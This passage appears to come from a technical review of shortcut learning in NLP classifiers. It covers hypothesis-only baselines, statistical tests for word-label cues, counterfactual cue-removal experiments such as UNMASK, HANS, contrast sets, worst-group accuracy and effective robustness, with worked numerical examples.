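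It also helps to compare the score with that of a model that sees the whole input. *Adversarial NLI* (2019) introduced a dataset in three rounds, written to fool existing models. A hypothesis-only version of RoBERTa scored 42.6% on the second round and 41.5% on the third, while RoBERTa with both premise and hypothesis scored 43.3% and 43.0%. On SNLI, the hypothesis-only model scored 47.0% and the full model scored 83.5%. Seeing the premise thus added 36.5 points on SNLI but only about one point on the later rounds of the new dataset. The full model also reached about 86% on MNLI, so the training data did not cause its low scores on those rounds. The paper concludes that the test questions were too hard for the model.

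Partial-input baselines are still used. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026), for example, builds one from ELECTRA, a model similar to BERT.

### From the dataset to the model

A hypothesis-only classifier can only use cues in the hypothesis, but a model that sees both sentences might ignore those cues. To test this, Gururangan and colleagues split each test set into "easy" examples, which their hypothesis-only classifier got right, and "hard" ones, which it got wrong. The best of three models given both sentences scored 93.4% on the easy part of SNLI and 72.7% on the hard part. On matched MNLI, it scored 87.6% and 64.1%.

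Gururangan and colleagues conclude that such models rely heavily on cues in the hypothesis. The gap is consistent with that conclusion but is weak evidence on its own. The hard part probably contains more unusual and ambiguous examples, on which a model without shortcuts would also do worse. Also, a model that relied only on the same cues as the hypothesis-only classifier would have got nearly all the hard examples wrong.

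In "Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't" (2022), Srikanth and Rudinger proposed testing full-input models with counterfactuals instead of inferring their behaviour from the baseline, according to *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023). *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) makes the same distinction for a newer task, in which a judge model reads the record of an AI agent's failed run and has to find the error. The paper first checks whether the answer is predictable from part of the record, then moves one cue and leaves the error where it was, so any change in the judge's answer must come from the cue.

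Before anyone can edit a cue, though, they have to know what it is.

### Counting words and labels

The simplest statistic is the share of a word's occurrences that go with each label. Among the SNLI hypotheses that Poliak and colleagues examined, "nobody" occurred only in contradictions, and "sleeping" occurred in them 88% of the time. Most captions describe somebody doing something, so an easy way to contradict one is to say that the person is asleep. Gururangan and colleagues suggest that "cat" signals contradiction because so many of the photos show dogs. They also trace some cues to the instructions, whose sample answers included "There are animals outdoors" for entailment. "Animal" and "outdoors" became two of the words most typical of entailed hypotheses.

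Hypothesis length is also a cue. About half of SNLI hypotheses with at least 12 words are neutral, because adding a detail is an easy way to write something that might be true. About half of those with five words or fewer are entailed.

To rank words, Gururangan and colleagues used pointwise mutual information (PMI), which compares how often a word and a label occur together with how often they would if they were independent:

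PMI(w, y) = log [P(w, y) / (P(w) P(y))] = log [P(y|w) / P(y)]

Suppose that a dataset has three equally common labels and that a word occurs in 400 examples, of which 180 are contradictions. Then P(y|w) is 0.45 and the PMI is ln(0.45/0.333), or 0.30. A word that occurs only once, in a contradiction, has a PMI of ln 3, or 1.10, so it ranks much higher, although one occurrence is no evidence of a pattern. Gururangan and colleagues added 100 to every word-label count, which lowers the two values to 0.18 and 0.007. The more frequent word now ranks higher, as it should, but the ranking depends on the choice of 100.

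Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, replaced this ranking with a significance test. If a word carries no information about the label, the share of its occurrences that go with a given label should be close to some baseline p₀, which is 1/3 for three balanced labels. The test measures how far the observed share p̂ is from p₀, in units of the variation expected by chance over n occurrences:

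z = (p̂ − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀)/n)

For the word with 180 contradictions in 400 examples, this gives

z = (0.45 − 0.333) / √(0.333 × 0.667 / 400) ≈ 4.95

By chance, about 133 of the 400 examples would be contradictions, with a standard deviation of 9.4. The count of 180 is nearly five standard deviations higher.

For one word chosen in advance, a z of 2.33 would be significant at the 0.01 level. But Gardner and colleagues tested all 28,000 or so words in SNLI, and at that threshold about 280 would appear to signal contradiction even if none did. They therefore applied a Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests. The corrected level, 0.01/28,000, is about 3.6 in ten million and requires a z of about 4.96. The example word just misses this threshold, but would pass with 181 contradictions. It passes at an overall level of 0.05, where the threshold is about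 4.6. A word that falls short may still be a cue, because the correction sets a strict limit on false alarms.

The test can detect smaller imbalances in words that occur more often. To reach significance at the stricter level, a word that occurs 40 times would need about 70% of its occurrences to be in contradictions, compared with about 45% for 400 occurrences and 34.5% for 40,000. Very common words with slight imbalances can therefore have the highest scores. In SNLI, "for" and "to" had the highest z for the neutral label, and "there" had the highest for entailment. A ranking by PMI would put these words far down the list.

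Gardner and colleagues also explain why larger datasets have more detectable cues. In their model, a person collects examples with two labels and discards a fraction r of the negative examples that contain a particular word. For every positive example with that word, 1 − r negative ones remain, so the positive share is 1/(2 − r). If r is 0.1, the share is 52.6%, which gives a z of 0.5 over 100 occurrences of the word but 5.3 over 10,000. Collecting more data in the same way makes the correlation easier to detect but doesn't reduce it.

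To see whether models learn these associations, Gardner and colleagues gave single words to ALBERT, a compact relative of BERT that had been fine-tuned on SNLI. Each word appeared once as the premise with an empty hypothesis and once the other way round. For each label, they compared the 50 words with the highest z and the 50 with the lowest. The high-scoring words raised the model's probability for the label by 14.7 points for entailment, 12.5 for contradiction and 7.9 for neutral. The model had clearly learned the associations, but a lone word is a very unnatural input, and they acknowledge that the model may treat the same word differently in a sentence.

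### Should a single word be informative?

Gardner and colleagues use the term "competency problem" for a task in which no single feature carries information about the label. They argue that all language understanding tasks should be treated this way. The word "amazing", for example, can appear in a negated or sarcastic sentence, and a competent reader would not judge a review by that word alone. On this view, every correlation between a word and a label is spurious, including the one between "amazing" and praise. Gardner and colleagues grant that using this correlation makes sense for sorting film reviews accurately, but they object to it when the goal is to find out whether a machine understands language.

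Eisenstein objects that this standard condemns nearly all ordinary language. The argument uses a small artificial grammar. Positive reviews have the form "is delicious" with probability β₊, and otherwise "isn't disappointing". Negative reviews have the form "is disappointing" with probability β₋, and otherwise "isn't delicious". Suppose that people seldom use negation, so that β₊ is 0.95 and β₋ is 0.90. If half of the reviews are positive, the share of reviews containing "delicious" that are positive is

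0.95 / (0.95 + 0.10) ≈ 90%

"Delicious" is informative because of what it means and because negation is rare, not because anyone discarded examples or because there is a confounder. It carries no information only if β₊ = 1 − β₋, and "isn't" carries none only if β₊ = β₋. Both conditions hold only when exactly half of the positive reviews and exactly half of the negative reviews contain a negation. A larger grammar would add more such conditions, so real text will almost never meet them all.

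Even in the perfectly balanced case, replacing "delicious" with "disappointing" reverses the label, and so does removing the negation. A word can therefore determine the label without correlating with it. Eisenstein recommends concentrating on words like "pizza", which can correlate with praise even though changing them would leave the correct label the same. Joshi and colleagues add that negation words satisfy neither standard, because the label does depend on them.

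Eisenstein's objection leaves the z-test useful, but as a way of finding suspects, which someone who knows the task still has to judge.

### Writing cues as small programs

Word counts also miss cues that involve both sentences, such as how many words they share. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) automates both the search for such cues and the experiment on the model. It represents each suspected cue as an executable predicate, a line of Python that returns true or false for any example. One predicate is true if the hypothesis has more than 1.5 times as many words as the premise. Because each predicate is a program, it always returns the same result for the same example and can be applied to a whole dataset with very little computation.

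For MNLI, GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, received 5,000 training examples in batches of 40, without the labels. It proposed superficial patterns that recurred in each batch and wrote a predicate for each pattern. A second language model, Qwen3-32B, compared the pattern descriptions with what the predicates did on the examples, and GPT-4o rewrote the faulty predicates. After repairs and the removal of duplicates, 172 of the original 625 proposals remained.

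Statistical tests then reduced these to ten. Ravuru and Srivastava set aside 30% of the 5,000 examples for validation and used the rest for discovery. For each predicate and label, they counted how many examples had both, only one or neither. Fisher's exact test gives the probability of counts at least this uneven if the cue and the label were unrelated, and it is exact even when the counts are small. The odds ratio measures the strength of the association by dividing the odds of the label with the cue by the odds without it. For the word with 180 contradictions in 400 examples, the odds with the word are 180 to 220. If a third of the other examples are contradictions, the odds without it are 1 to 2, and the ratio is about 1.6. They required a ratio of at least 1.5.

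With 172 predicates and three labels, there are 516 tests. The researchers used the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure rather than a Bonferroni correction, to limit the expected share of false discoveries among the accepted results. The procedure sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last one that is no larger than its rank times 0.05/516, and accepts that result and all those before it. The largest accepted p-value was 0.004, about 40 times the Bonferroni limit, so this procedure misses fewer real cues than Bonferroni but accepts more false ones. As a safeguard, the researchers also required each association to be significant in the validation set.

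The researchers applied two more filters. The first removed predicates that were true of more than 90% of examples with the label, because they were probably part of the label's definition. This cutoff is rough, and the predicate "more than two words in common" narrowly passed because it was true of 88.5% of entailed examples. The second filter removed predicates that predicted the label poorly. The researchers then grouped predicates that tended to be true of the same examples, and kept the ten with the best combination of strength, frequency and precision.

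### Removing the cue and measuring the change

The first check on the model uses existing examples. For a cue associated with contradiction, the researchers took the examples that contained the cue but had a different correct label, and tested whether the model predicted contradiction more often for these than for examples without the cue. This works like a reversed split, but the examples may also differ in other ways that make contradiction look plausible. All ten MNLI cues passed this check on both BERT and RoBERTa, so it did not distinguish between them.

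The second check edits the cue. *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* calls tests with label-preserving edits invariance tests and those with label-flipping edits sensitivity tests. Ravuru and Srivastava's check is an invariance test:

1. GPT-4o rewrites an example to remove the cue while keeping the correct label.
2. The predicate is run again, to confirm that the cue has gone.
3. Qwen3-32B labels the new text without being told the original label. If the two labels differ, GPT-4o gets feedback and tries again.
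4. The classifier reads both versions. For each pair, the researchers record Δp, its probability for the associated label after the edit minus its probability before.

They count a cue as exploited if the average Δp is a drop of more than three percentage points and the drop is significant at the 0.01 level in a paired t-test. A paired test compares each text with its edited version, so differences between texts do not obscure the effect.

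In one example, the premise is that both Hindu and Buddhist temples in Nepal may take the pagoda form. The original hypothesis is that neither may, because "no one knows this construction style". The edited hypothesis is that the temples "cannot use the pagoda form because this construction style is unknown". The edit removes "neither" and "no one", but the hypothesis still contradicts the premise.

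The table shows the outcome for the ten MNLI cues. The verdicts were the same in all three training runs of each model.

| Cue | Associated label | Odds ratio | Edited pairs | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than two words in common | entailment | 3.49 | 106 | yes | yes |
| More than half of the shorter sentence's words in common | entailment | 3.18 | 188 | yes | yes |
| Shared words above 40% of all distinct words | entailment | 3.08 | 141 | yes | yes |
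| Negation word in the hypothesis | contradiction | 2.86 | 421 | yes | yes |
| "Never", "none", "nothing" or "nowhere" in only one sentence | contradiction | 5.58 | 152 | yes | yes |
| Hypothesis over 1.5 times as long as the premise | neutral | 3.26 | 93 | yes | yes |
| "There", "was", "is" or "are" in the premise, "no" or "none" in the hypothesis | contradiction | 5.39 | 78 | yes | no |
| "And", "but" or "however" in the premise, "never" or "always" in the hypothesis | contradiction | 3.35 | 75 | yes | no |
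| Absolute words in both sentences, negative in only one | contradiction | 8.05 | 47 | yes | no |
| "Always", "all" or "every" in the premise, "never", "none" or "no" in the hypothesis | contradiction | 10.01 | 27 | no | no |

BERT exploited nine of the ten cues and RoBERTa six. Removing word overlap had the largest effects, lowering the probability of entailment by 11 to 15 points on average. The cue with the highest odds ratio, 10.01, was the only one neither model exploited by this test. Ravuru and Srivastava take this as evidence that a strong correlation in the data does not guarantee that a model uses it.

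That conclusion is sound in principle, but this cue is a poor illustration of it, because nobody yet knows whether BERT uses the cue. Its average effect was a drop of 7.4 points, slightly more than for two of the cues that BERT did exploit, but the test had only 27 pairs, compared with 78 and 75 for those two. The researchers estimated that a test of that size had about a one in three chance of detecting an effect as large as the one they observed. A reliable test at the 0.01 level would need roughly 120 pairs.

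The evidence that RoBERTa ignores some of BERT's cues is strongest for "there is" followed by "no" or "none", where 78 edited pairs produced practically no change in RoBERTa's predictions. The tests on the other two cues showed a trend towards an effect, but it was not statistically significant, and one of the tests had only 47 pairs.

### How far to trust the edits

The test assumes that the edits keep the correct label. A graduate-level reviewer checked 100 accepted edits, 50 from MNLI and 50 from CivilComments, a dataset of online comments labelled toxic or not. The correct label was unchanged in 94 of them, 45 from MNLI and 49 from CivilComments. Most failures were slight changes in meaning, such as "never" becoming "rarely".

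Even a few such failures could matter, because the effects are small. If one MNLI edit in ten changed the correct label, and each of those edits lowered the model's probability from 100% to zero, the average would drop by ten points. This case is extreme, but the drop is larger than the effect of several cues in the table. Comparing the two models partly guards against this error, because both were tested on the same edited texts. A change in the correct label should have affected RoBERTa too, so its steady predictions on the "there is" cue make it likely that BERT's drop there came from the cue.

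A further problem is that when several of the ten cues occur in one text, GPT-4o tries to remove them all. The edit to the Nepal example removed four at once, so any change in the prediction is attributed to all four. Each Δp is therefore an upper limit on a cue's own contribution, as Ravuru and Srivastava acknowledge. On CivilComments they also ran a stricter test that removed one cue and kept the others. All ten cues had passed the test that removed cues jointly, but one, interjections, failed the stricter test on BERT.

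The predicates can also understate a model's reliance on a cue. The list of negation words includes "can't" but not "cannot", so the Nepal edit counts as having removed the negation even though the new hypothesis contains "cannot". If BERT also treats "cannot" as a sign of contradiction, its prediction will barely change, and the test will underestimate its reliance on negation.

The sentiment experiments show how the test treats label-relevant words. On SST-2, a set of short film-review excerpts, and IMDB, a set of full-length reviews, the ten selected predicates were all lists of evaluative words like "terrible" and "superb", with odds ratios averaging about 5. Five of the SST-2 cues and eight of the IMDB cues occurred often enough to test, and the edits confirmed none of them. The average change was 0.3 points on SST-2 and 0.7 on IMDB.

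Ravuru and Srivastava expected this result, since reviewers express their verdict with sentiment words. But BERT may still use these words. An edit that removes "terrible" has to keep the review negative, so the new text contains other criticism for the model to use, and a long IMDB review usually contains plenty already. The experiment used only one model and one training run. None of the tested predicates was a name like "Spielberg", so the experiment provides no evidence about that kind of shortcut.

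The CivilComments results show that the test alone cannot separate cues from content. The largest effect there, a drop of 67 points for BERT, came from removing insults such as "idiot" and "stupid". Insults are arguably part of what makes a comment toxic, much as "terrible" is part of what makes a review negative. Whether removing them preserves the label depends on what counts as toxic, and the pipeline leaves that judgement to a language model.

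UNMASK can't detect shortcuts based on topic, style or tone. These have no fixed list of words, and Ravuru and Srivastava note that nobody can write a deterministic predicate for them. Among the shortcuts it can detect, it finds more than word counts do. On CivilComments, a PMI ranking produced ten insults and no identity terms, while UNMASK's ten predicates included mentions of race, religion and sexual orientation, and covered six of the dataset's eight identity groups. The confirmed predicates can also define the groups that some debiasing methods need, and the discovery stages work on preference data too. A full run on MNLI cost less than $10 in language model fees.

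GPT-4o's success in finding word overlap and negation is less impressive because researchers had documented both years before it was trained, so it may have learned about them in training. An open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b, found the same main types of cue, but it could have learned about them in the same way.

### Starting from the model or from concepts

Another approach starts with the model and uses attribution methods, which estimate how much each word of a text contributed to a prediction. Tianlu Wang, Sridhar and colleagues (2022) used them to find the words that matter to a classifier, then compared datasets to see which of those words stay important. A word that matters in film reviews but not in reviews of other products is a likely shortcut. This avoids testing many correlations that the model never learned. However, as Ravuru and Srivastava point out, the method can recognize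 a shortcut only if at least one of the datasets lacks it. SNLI and MNLI were collected in the same way and therefore contain many of the same writing habits, so comparing them would make negation look like a genuine sign of contradiction.

Zhou and colleagues (2024) looked for correlations at the level of concepts. Kocak, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *CURE*, report that they found a classifier based on Llama 2 that associated the concept of food with positive reviews on Yelp. The association does not depend on any one word, since a review can be about food while mentioning only lasagna or breading. Kocak and colleagues use the same annotation procedure, in which a language model assigns a concept to each text and merges similar concepts. They then measure each concept's association with the labels by its mutual information:

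I(c; Y) = Σ P(c, y) log [P(c, y) / (P(c) P(y))]

where the sum runs over the labels y. Each term is a PMI weighted by how often the concept and label occur together, so common concepts count for more. Suppose that half of all reviews are positive. If 30% are about food and 80% of those are positive, the score is 0.058. A concept found in only 1% of reviews, all of them positive, scores 0.007.

Concepts can capture the topical shortcuts that predicates miss, but they are harder to test. A language model's concept labels are less reproducible than a program's output, and an editor cannot change a review's topic from a meal to a car park without changing other parts of the review. Also, not every correlated concept is spurious. On IMDB, most of the reviews that GPT-4o labelled as humorous were positive, and Kocak and colleagues argue that this reflects a real tendency for humour to accompany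 positive feelings, which may be a legitimate signal for a classifier to use.

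## Measuring generalisation when the correlation changes

Once researchers know that a model relies on a cue, they need to measure the harm before they try to fix the model. They should choose the test before seeing any results, because different tests rank the same models differently, and someone who chooses afterwards can usually find a test that makes their preferred fix look good.

Suppose a test set has 1,000 film reviews, half of them positive, and a cue (an actor's name) agrees with the label in 95% of the reviews. Grouping the reviews by label and cue gives four groups. A reversed split has the same four groups, but the cue agrees with the label in only 5% of the reviews.

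| Group | Ordinary test | Reversed split |
|---|---|---|
| Positive, names the actor | 475 | 25 |
| Positive, does not name the actor | 25 | 475 |
| Negative, names the actor | 25 | 475 |
| Negative, does not name the actor | 475 | 25 |

A model that uses only the name gets every review right in the first and last groups and every review wrong in the other two. It scores 95% on the ordinary test, 0% on its worst group and 5% on the reversed split. The next table compares it with two other imaginary models.

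| Model | Ordinary test | Worst group | Reversed split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses only the name | 95.0% | 0% | 5.0% |
| Uses only the content, 85% right in every group | 85.0% | 85% | 85.0% |
| Uses both, 98% right where the name agrees with the label and 60% where it does not | 96.1% | 60% | 61.9% |

The ordinary test ranks the model that uses both the name and the reviewer's opinion first, and ranks the model that uses only the name above the one that uses only the opinion. The other two measures rank the opinion-only model first.

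### Worst-group accuracy and reversed splits

Let a be a model's accuracy where the cue agrees with the label and d its accuracy where the cue misleads. On a test set where the cue agrees in a fraction q of the examples,

accuracy = q·a + (1 − q)·d

This is a straight line in q, so the ordinary test (q = 0.95) and the reversed split (q = 0.05) are enough to predict the score at any strength of the correlation. The prediction holds only if nothing else about the data changes. Matton and colleagues make this condition precise by considering all test distributions of the form

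P(Y) P(S|Y) P(C|Y) P(X|C,S)

where Y is the label, S the cue, C the label-relevant content and X the text. Only P(S|Y), the association between cue and label, may differ from the training data. They call a predictor shortcut-invariant if its expected loss is the same on every distribution in this family.

Results on a reversed split can mislead when reported alone. A model that treated the name as a sign of the opposite verdict would score 95% on that split. A remedy that overcorrects can therefore look successful until someone also checks the ordinary test.

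Worst-group accuracy does not reward overcorrection, because a model has to do well in every group. A standard dataset for it is CivilComments-WILDS, a version of the CivilComments toxicity data. It belongs to WILDS, a collection of datasets with realistic differences between training and test data. Ravuru and Srivastava report the lowest accuracy among 16 groups, one for each combination of two labels and eight identities. It can show that a model flags harmless comments because they mention a religion, even if such comments are too rare to affect average accuracy.

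The measure is also noisy because those comments are rare. If a model's true accuracy in a group is 80%, its measured accuracy has a standard error of 8 points with 25 examples and 1.8 points with 475. Taking the minimum makes this worse. A model with a true accuracy of 80% in each of 16 separate groups of 25 examples would have an expected worst-group score of about 66%. Somebody also has to define the groups, so the measure can miss a cue that nobody has labelled.

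### HANS and other challenge sets

A challenge set tests a model for a suspected weakness. The best known for natural language inference (NLI) is HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems). *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) introduced it to expose three rules of thumb that models may follow. A model that follows the lexical overlap heuristic assumes that a premise entails any sentence made from its words. The subsequence heuristic covers only sentences that appear as an unbroken run of words in the premise, and the constituent heuristic covers only those runs that are also complete grammatical units.

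The table gives an example of each mistake, with BERT's accuracy on the sentence pairs where the heuristic gives the right answer and on those where it gives the wrong one.

| Heuristic | Premise | Hypothesis that does not follow | Heuristic right | Heuristic wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | The doctor was paid by the actor. | The doctor paid the actor. | 95% | 16% |
| Subsequence | The doctor near the actor danced. | The actor danced. | 99% | 4% |
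| Constituent | If the artist slept, the actor ran. | The artist slept. | 98% | 16% |

BERT scored 84% on MNLI, the dataset it was trained on, but averaged 55% over the six parts of HANS. That average is close to the 50% expected from guessing, but guessing would score about 50% on each part. BERT almost always answered "entailment", so it scored well on the parts where that was correct and badly on the rest. A single overall score hides this difference, so results on HANS are much more informative when researchers report the entailment and non-entailment examples separately.

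McCoy and colleagues generated 1,000 sentence pairs from each of 30 templates. They chose words so that every sentence was plausible, which prevents a model from succeeding by rejecting odd hypotheses. Where a template depended on how a verb can be used, they chose only verbs that appeared at least 50 times in each relevant construction in the MNLI training data, so a model can't fail just because it wasn't trained on the verb in that use.

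The templates also show which inferences BERT gets wrong. It always wrongly predicted that "The senators mentioned the artist" entails "The artist mentioned the senators". It got 39% right when the premise was that the doctors saw two groups of people and the hypothesis was that one group saw the other.

HANS is harder for people than MNLI, but people do not make the same mistakes as the models. The 95 online workers who passed simple control questions averaged 76% accuracy, and three linguists averaged 97%. The workers were about equally accurate when the correct answer was entailment (75%) and when it was not (77%).

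### Contrast sets

HANS tests particular heuristics with artificial sentences. *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020) proposed making small edits to real test examples that usually change the correct label. An original and its edited versions form a contrast set, which is used for testing instead of training.

Gardner and colleagues recommend that a dataset's creators write the edits before releasing it. The creators know what the dataset should test, and writing the edits before release means they decide in advance what would count as success. The editors should not look at a model's answers while they work, because their edits would then target that model's quirks. For most of the ten datasets in the paper, an edit took one to three minutes, so 1,000 edits would take roughly a week of work.

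The consistency score is the share of contrast sets in which a model gets every item right, including the original. The table gives results for five datasets, in per cent.

| Dataset | Task | Original test | Edited examples | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | Is the film review positive or negative? | 93.8 | 84.2 | 77.8 |
| PERSPECTRUM | Does the argument support the claim? | 90.3 | 85.7 | 78.8 |
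| BoolQ | Yes-or-no questions about a passage | 86.1 | 71.1 | 59.0 |
| NLVR2 | Is the sentence true of the two photos? | 76.4 | 61.1 | 30.1 |
| UD English | Which word does the prepositional phrase modify? | 64.7 | 46.0 | 17.3 |

Consistency is usually lower than accuracy, even for a model without shortcuts, because one mistake makes the whole set count as wrong. If a model gets 90% of items right and its errors are independent, it gets all four items in a set right 0.9⁴ ≈ 66% of the time. At the same accuracy, consistency would be 90% if every set with an error were entirely wrong, and 60% if no set had more than one error.

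Comparing the consistency score with the one expected from independent errors shows how the errors are distributed. In the UD English sets, the two sentences of a pair need different answers. In "They demanded talks with local US commanders", the "with" phrase belongs to "talks", while in "They demanded talks with great urgency" it belongs to "demanded". Independent errors would give a consistency of about 30%, but the parser achieved only 17.3%. Gardner and colleagues point out that it tended to choose the same word in both sentences, and so got one right and one wrong.

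The IMDB result looks much better but has a similar pattern. BERT got 6.2% of the originals and 15.8% of the edited reviews wrong, and about 22% of the pairs contained an error, which equals the sum of the two rates. If the 6.2% error rate also holds for the originals that were edited, almost no pair had two errors, so in nearly every pair that BERT failed, it must have given a positive and a negative review the same label. This could be due to an unnoticed cue or an edit too subtle for the model.

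BoolQ has the opposite pattern. Its sets contain the original question and, on average, nearly five edited ones. If the sets were equal in size and errors were independent, consistency would be around 17%, but the model reached 59%, so its errors were concentrated in a minority of sets. Because consistency depends on set size, scores are not comparable between datasets with sets of different sizes.

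Lower scores on the edits could mean that the edited texts are harder or badly written. To check, members of the research team labelled examples they had not written, and scored 94.3% on original IMDB reviews and 93.9% on edited ones. The drop was larger on Quoref, a reading comprehension dataset, from 95.2% to 88.4%. Gardner and colleagues also stress that a contrast set can only reveal failure. A perfect score does not prove that a model has learned the task, since nobody can write every possible edit.

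### The change in prediction when the cue changes

Contrast sets change the content of a text and keep the cue. The opposite test changes the cue but not the correct label, and measures how much the model's prediction changes, as in Ravuru and Srivastava's experiments on MNLI. This test directly measures reliance on one cue and works on unlabelled texts. But it does not measure competence, since a model that gives every text the same answer would show no change.

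The unit of measurement matters too. An ideal learner's log-odds shift by the same amount in every text, but the change in probability depends on the rest of the text. For example, a name might appear in 95% of positive training reviews and 5% of negative ones. Adding it raises the probability of a positive label by more than 80 points if the wording alone makes that label 20% likely, but by only about two points if the wording alone makes it 99.9% likely. An average in percentage points therefore depends on how many ambiguous texts the test contains, and two studies of the same model could report different averages for that reason alone.

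### Natural shifts and effective robustness

All these tests require someone to suspect a cue or write edits. A simpler option is to test the model on data for the same task from another source. BOSS, a benchmark from 2023, does this for five language tasks, including sentiment analysis, toxicity detection and natural language inference. Such a test can reveal the effects of cues that nobody has identified, but it can't show whether accuracy dropped because the new data lacks the cue, uses unfamiliar vocabulary, or is harder for any model.

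An improvement on such a test is also ambiguous, because a model that is better at the task in general usually does better on new data too. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models, mostly image classifiers, and plotted each one's accuracy on ordinary test data against its accuracy on shifted test data. With the axes stretched near 0% and 100%, the points often lay close to a straight line. For CIFAR-10, a set of small photos in ten categories, ordinary accuracy accounted for over 99% of the variation in accuracy on a newly collected test set. Changing the amount of training data, the length of training or the size of a model changed both accuracies together, so the model stayed on the line.

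A remedy should therefore get credit only for how far it lifts a model above the line. Taori and colleagues, in earlier work, named this height effective robustness:

ρ(f) = acc_out(f) − β(acc_in(f))

where acc_in and acc_out are the accuracies of model f on ordinary and shifted data, and β(acc_in) is the shifted accuracy that the line predicts. Suppose that ordinarily trained models with 84% accuracy score 60% on the shifted test, and those with 88% score 66%. A remedy raises a model's ordinary accuracy from 84% to 88% and its shifted accuracy from 60% to 67%. Six of the seven points gained are what any improvement of that size would have brought, and the effective robustness is one point.

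The calculation makes sense only where the line exists. One exception that Miller and colleagues found was a dataset of tissue images, where models with 95% ordinary accuracy scored anywhere from about 50% to 95% on images from a new hospital. Pre-training on other data also produced a different line on some tasks but not others. Their theory of the line assumes that the change in the data does not depend on the models being tested, and the line can disappear if an adversary chooses the change to lower their accuracy. Reversed splits and HANS come close to that case, because their designers chose examples on which a particular shortcut fails.

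*Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that noisy data together with irrelevant features can be enough to reverse the relationship between ordinary and out-of-distribution accuracy, making them negatively correlated. This can also happen when shortcut features are present. The name-only and content-only models are a simple case, since the one with the higher ordinary accuracy does far worse on the reversed split.

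### Random seeds and tuning

Models trained by the same procedure can have similar accuracy on data like their training data and still generalize very differently. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned BERT on MNLI 100 times, changing only the random seed, which determined the initial weights of the output layer and the order of the training examples. Accuracy on MNLI stayed between 83.6% and 84.8%. On the HANS examples where the lexical overlap heuristic is wrong, accuracy ranged from 5% to 55%, and on those that swap subject and object, it ranged from 0% to 66%.

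The 100 scores on the lexical overlap examples had a mean of 28% and a standard deviation of 12 points. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, a remedy with no effect will appear to raise the score by 10 points or more in about 28% of comparisons between one run with it and one run without it. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real 10-point gain at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would need about 23 runs with the remedy and 23 without. Scores varied less on other parts of HANS. All 100 models scored between 1% and 14% on the examples where the subsequence heuristic is wrong.

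McCoy and colleagues suggest that many solutions fit MNLI equally well, so small chance differences in training determine which one a model reaches. Later work by Juneja and colleagues (2022) supports this, according to *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023). They found that runs that did well on the lexical overlap examples and runs that did badly lie in separate basins, which are regions of low loss with higher loss between them. If so, an average over seeds mixes two kinds of model, so researchers should report the spread as well.

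This variation makes it easy to overfit to an out-of-distribution test. If someone trains BERT 20 times without any remedy and keeps the run with the best score on the lexical overlap examples, that score will average about 50%, compared with 28% for a single run. Trying 20 settings of a remedy and reporting the best one inflates the score in the same way. Tuning only on ordinary data avoids this problem but can favour models that use the shortcut. The safest procedure is to tune on one set of misleading examples and test once on another, with different sentence patterns and, if possible, a different cue.

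### When one cue replaces another

A good score on a challenge set may also mean that a model has swapped one shortcut for another. McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 sentence pairs built like those in HANS to the MNLI training data, and BERT then solved HANS almost perfectly. To find out what it had learned, they repeated the experiment, each time leaving some templates out of the training data and testing on those.

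Some of the learning transferred. After training without sentences that begin with adverbs such as "probably" and "certainly", BERT still classified 84% of the non-entailed examples and 96% of the entailed examples of this type correctly. It did worse on passive sentences in one experiment, where the training data included passives that did not entail the hypothesis but none that did. BERT then scored 0% on entailed pairs like "The authors were supported by the tourists" and "The tourists supported the authors", all of which it had got right before the extra training. McCoy and colleagues think it may have learned that a passive premise always means non-entailment. A test containing only non-entailed passives would have missed this failure and shown complete success.

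In about half of the MNLI examples that McCoy and colleagues found to contradict the lexical overlap heuristic, the premise has a negation that the hypothesis lacks, as in "I don't care" and "I care". Here too, a model can handle these examples by learning a rule about negation and keep the overlap heuristic for everything else.

One safeguard is to test on constructions that the remedy was not designed for. Sentences that compare two things, for example, do not occur in HANS. On these, the extra training raised BERT's accuracy on non-entailed pairs from 28% to 73% for short sentences, but only from 26% to 33% for long ones. Contrast sets also help. A careful edit changes the correct label but leaves both the old cue and its replacement unchanged, so a model that relies on either cue will tend to give both versions the same answer.

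### Consistency in current models

Tests on current models use the same principle. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that are easy for people, such as counting the mugs in a picture. The questions form 136 families of four, each with an original and three variants that change names, clause order or picture details but require the same skill. The correct answer may change too, so not all the edits preserve the label.

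Each model answered every question six times. The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. A stricter measure draws four of the six answers to each of the four questions in a family and gives the probability that all 16 are correct. If one of the six answers to a question is wrong, the chance that all four drawn for it are correct falls to one third. On this measure the five models averaged 86%, with GPT-6.2 Astra highest at 92.4%.

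The gap between the two measures is partly arithmetic, as it is for contrast sets. Gemini 4 Carbon was right 95.6% of the time, and 16 independent answers at that rate would all be correct in 49% of families. It actually scored 80.5%, because its errors were concentrated on particular questions that it got wrong repeatedly. If failures on the four questions in a family had been independent, the score would have been 77.4%, so failing one question was only a weak predictor of failing its variants. Kelly and colleagues infer that the models rarely lack the skill altogether and that something about a particular version causes the errors. In one family about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, while the other three questions caused few errors.

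These results are evidence that models are sensitive to details that should not matter, but 73% of wrong answers came from errors in visual perception, such as miscounting objects that partly hid each other, rather than from spurious correlations of the kind found in MNLI. The errors most like shortcuts made up about 8% of wrong answers. In these, a model solved the familiar version of an altered riddle or accepted a false premise. Giving Gemini 4 Carbon more time to reason raised its consistency from 55% to 98% on mathematical and symbolic tasks but only from 67% to 70% on visual ones.

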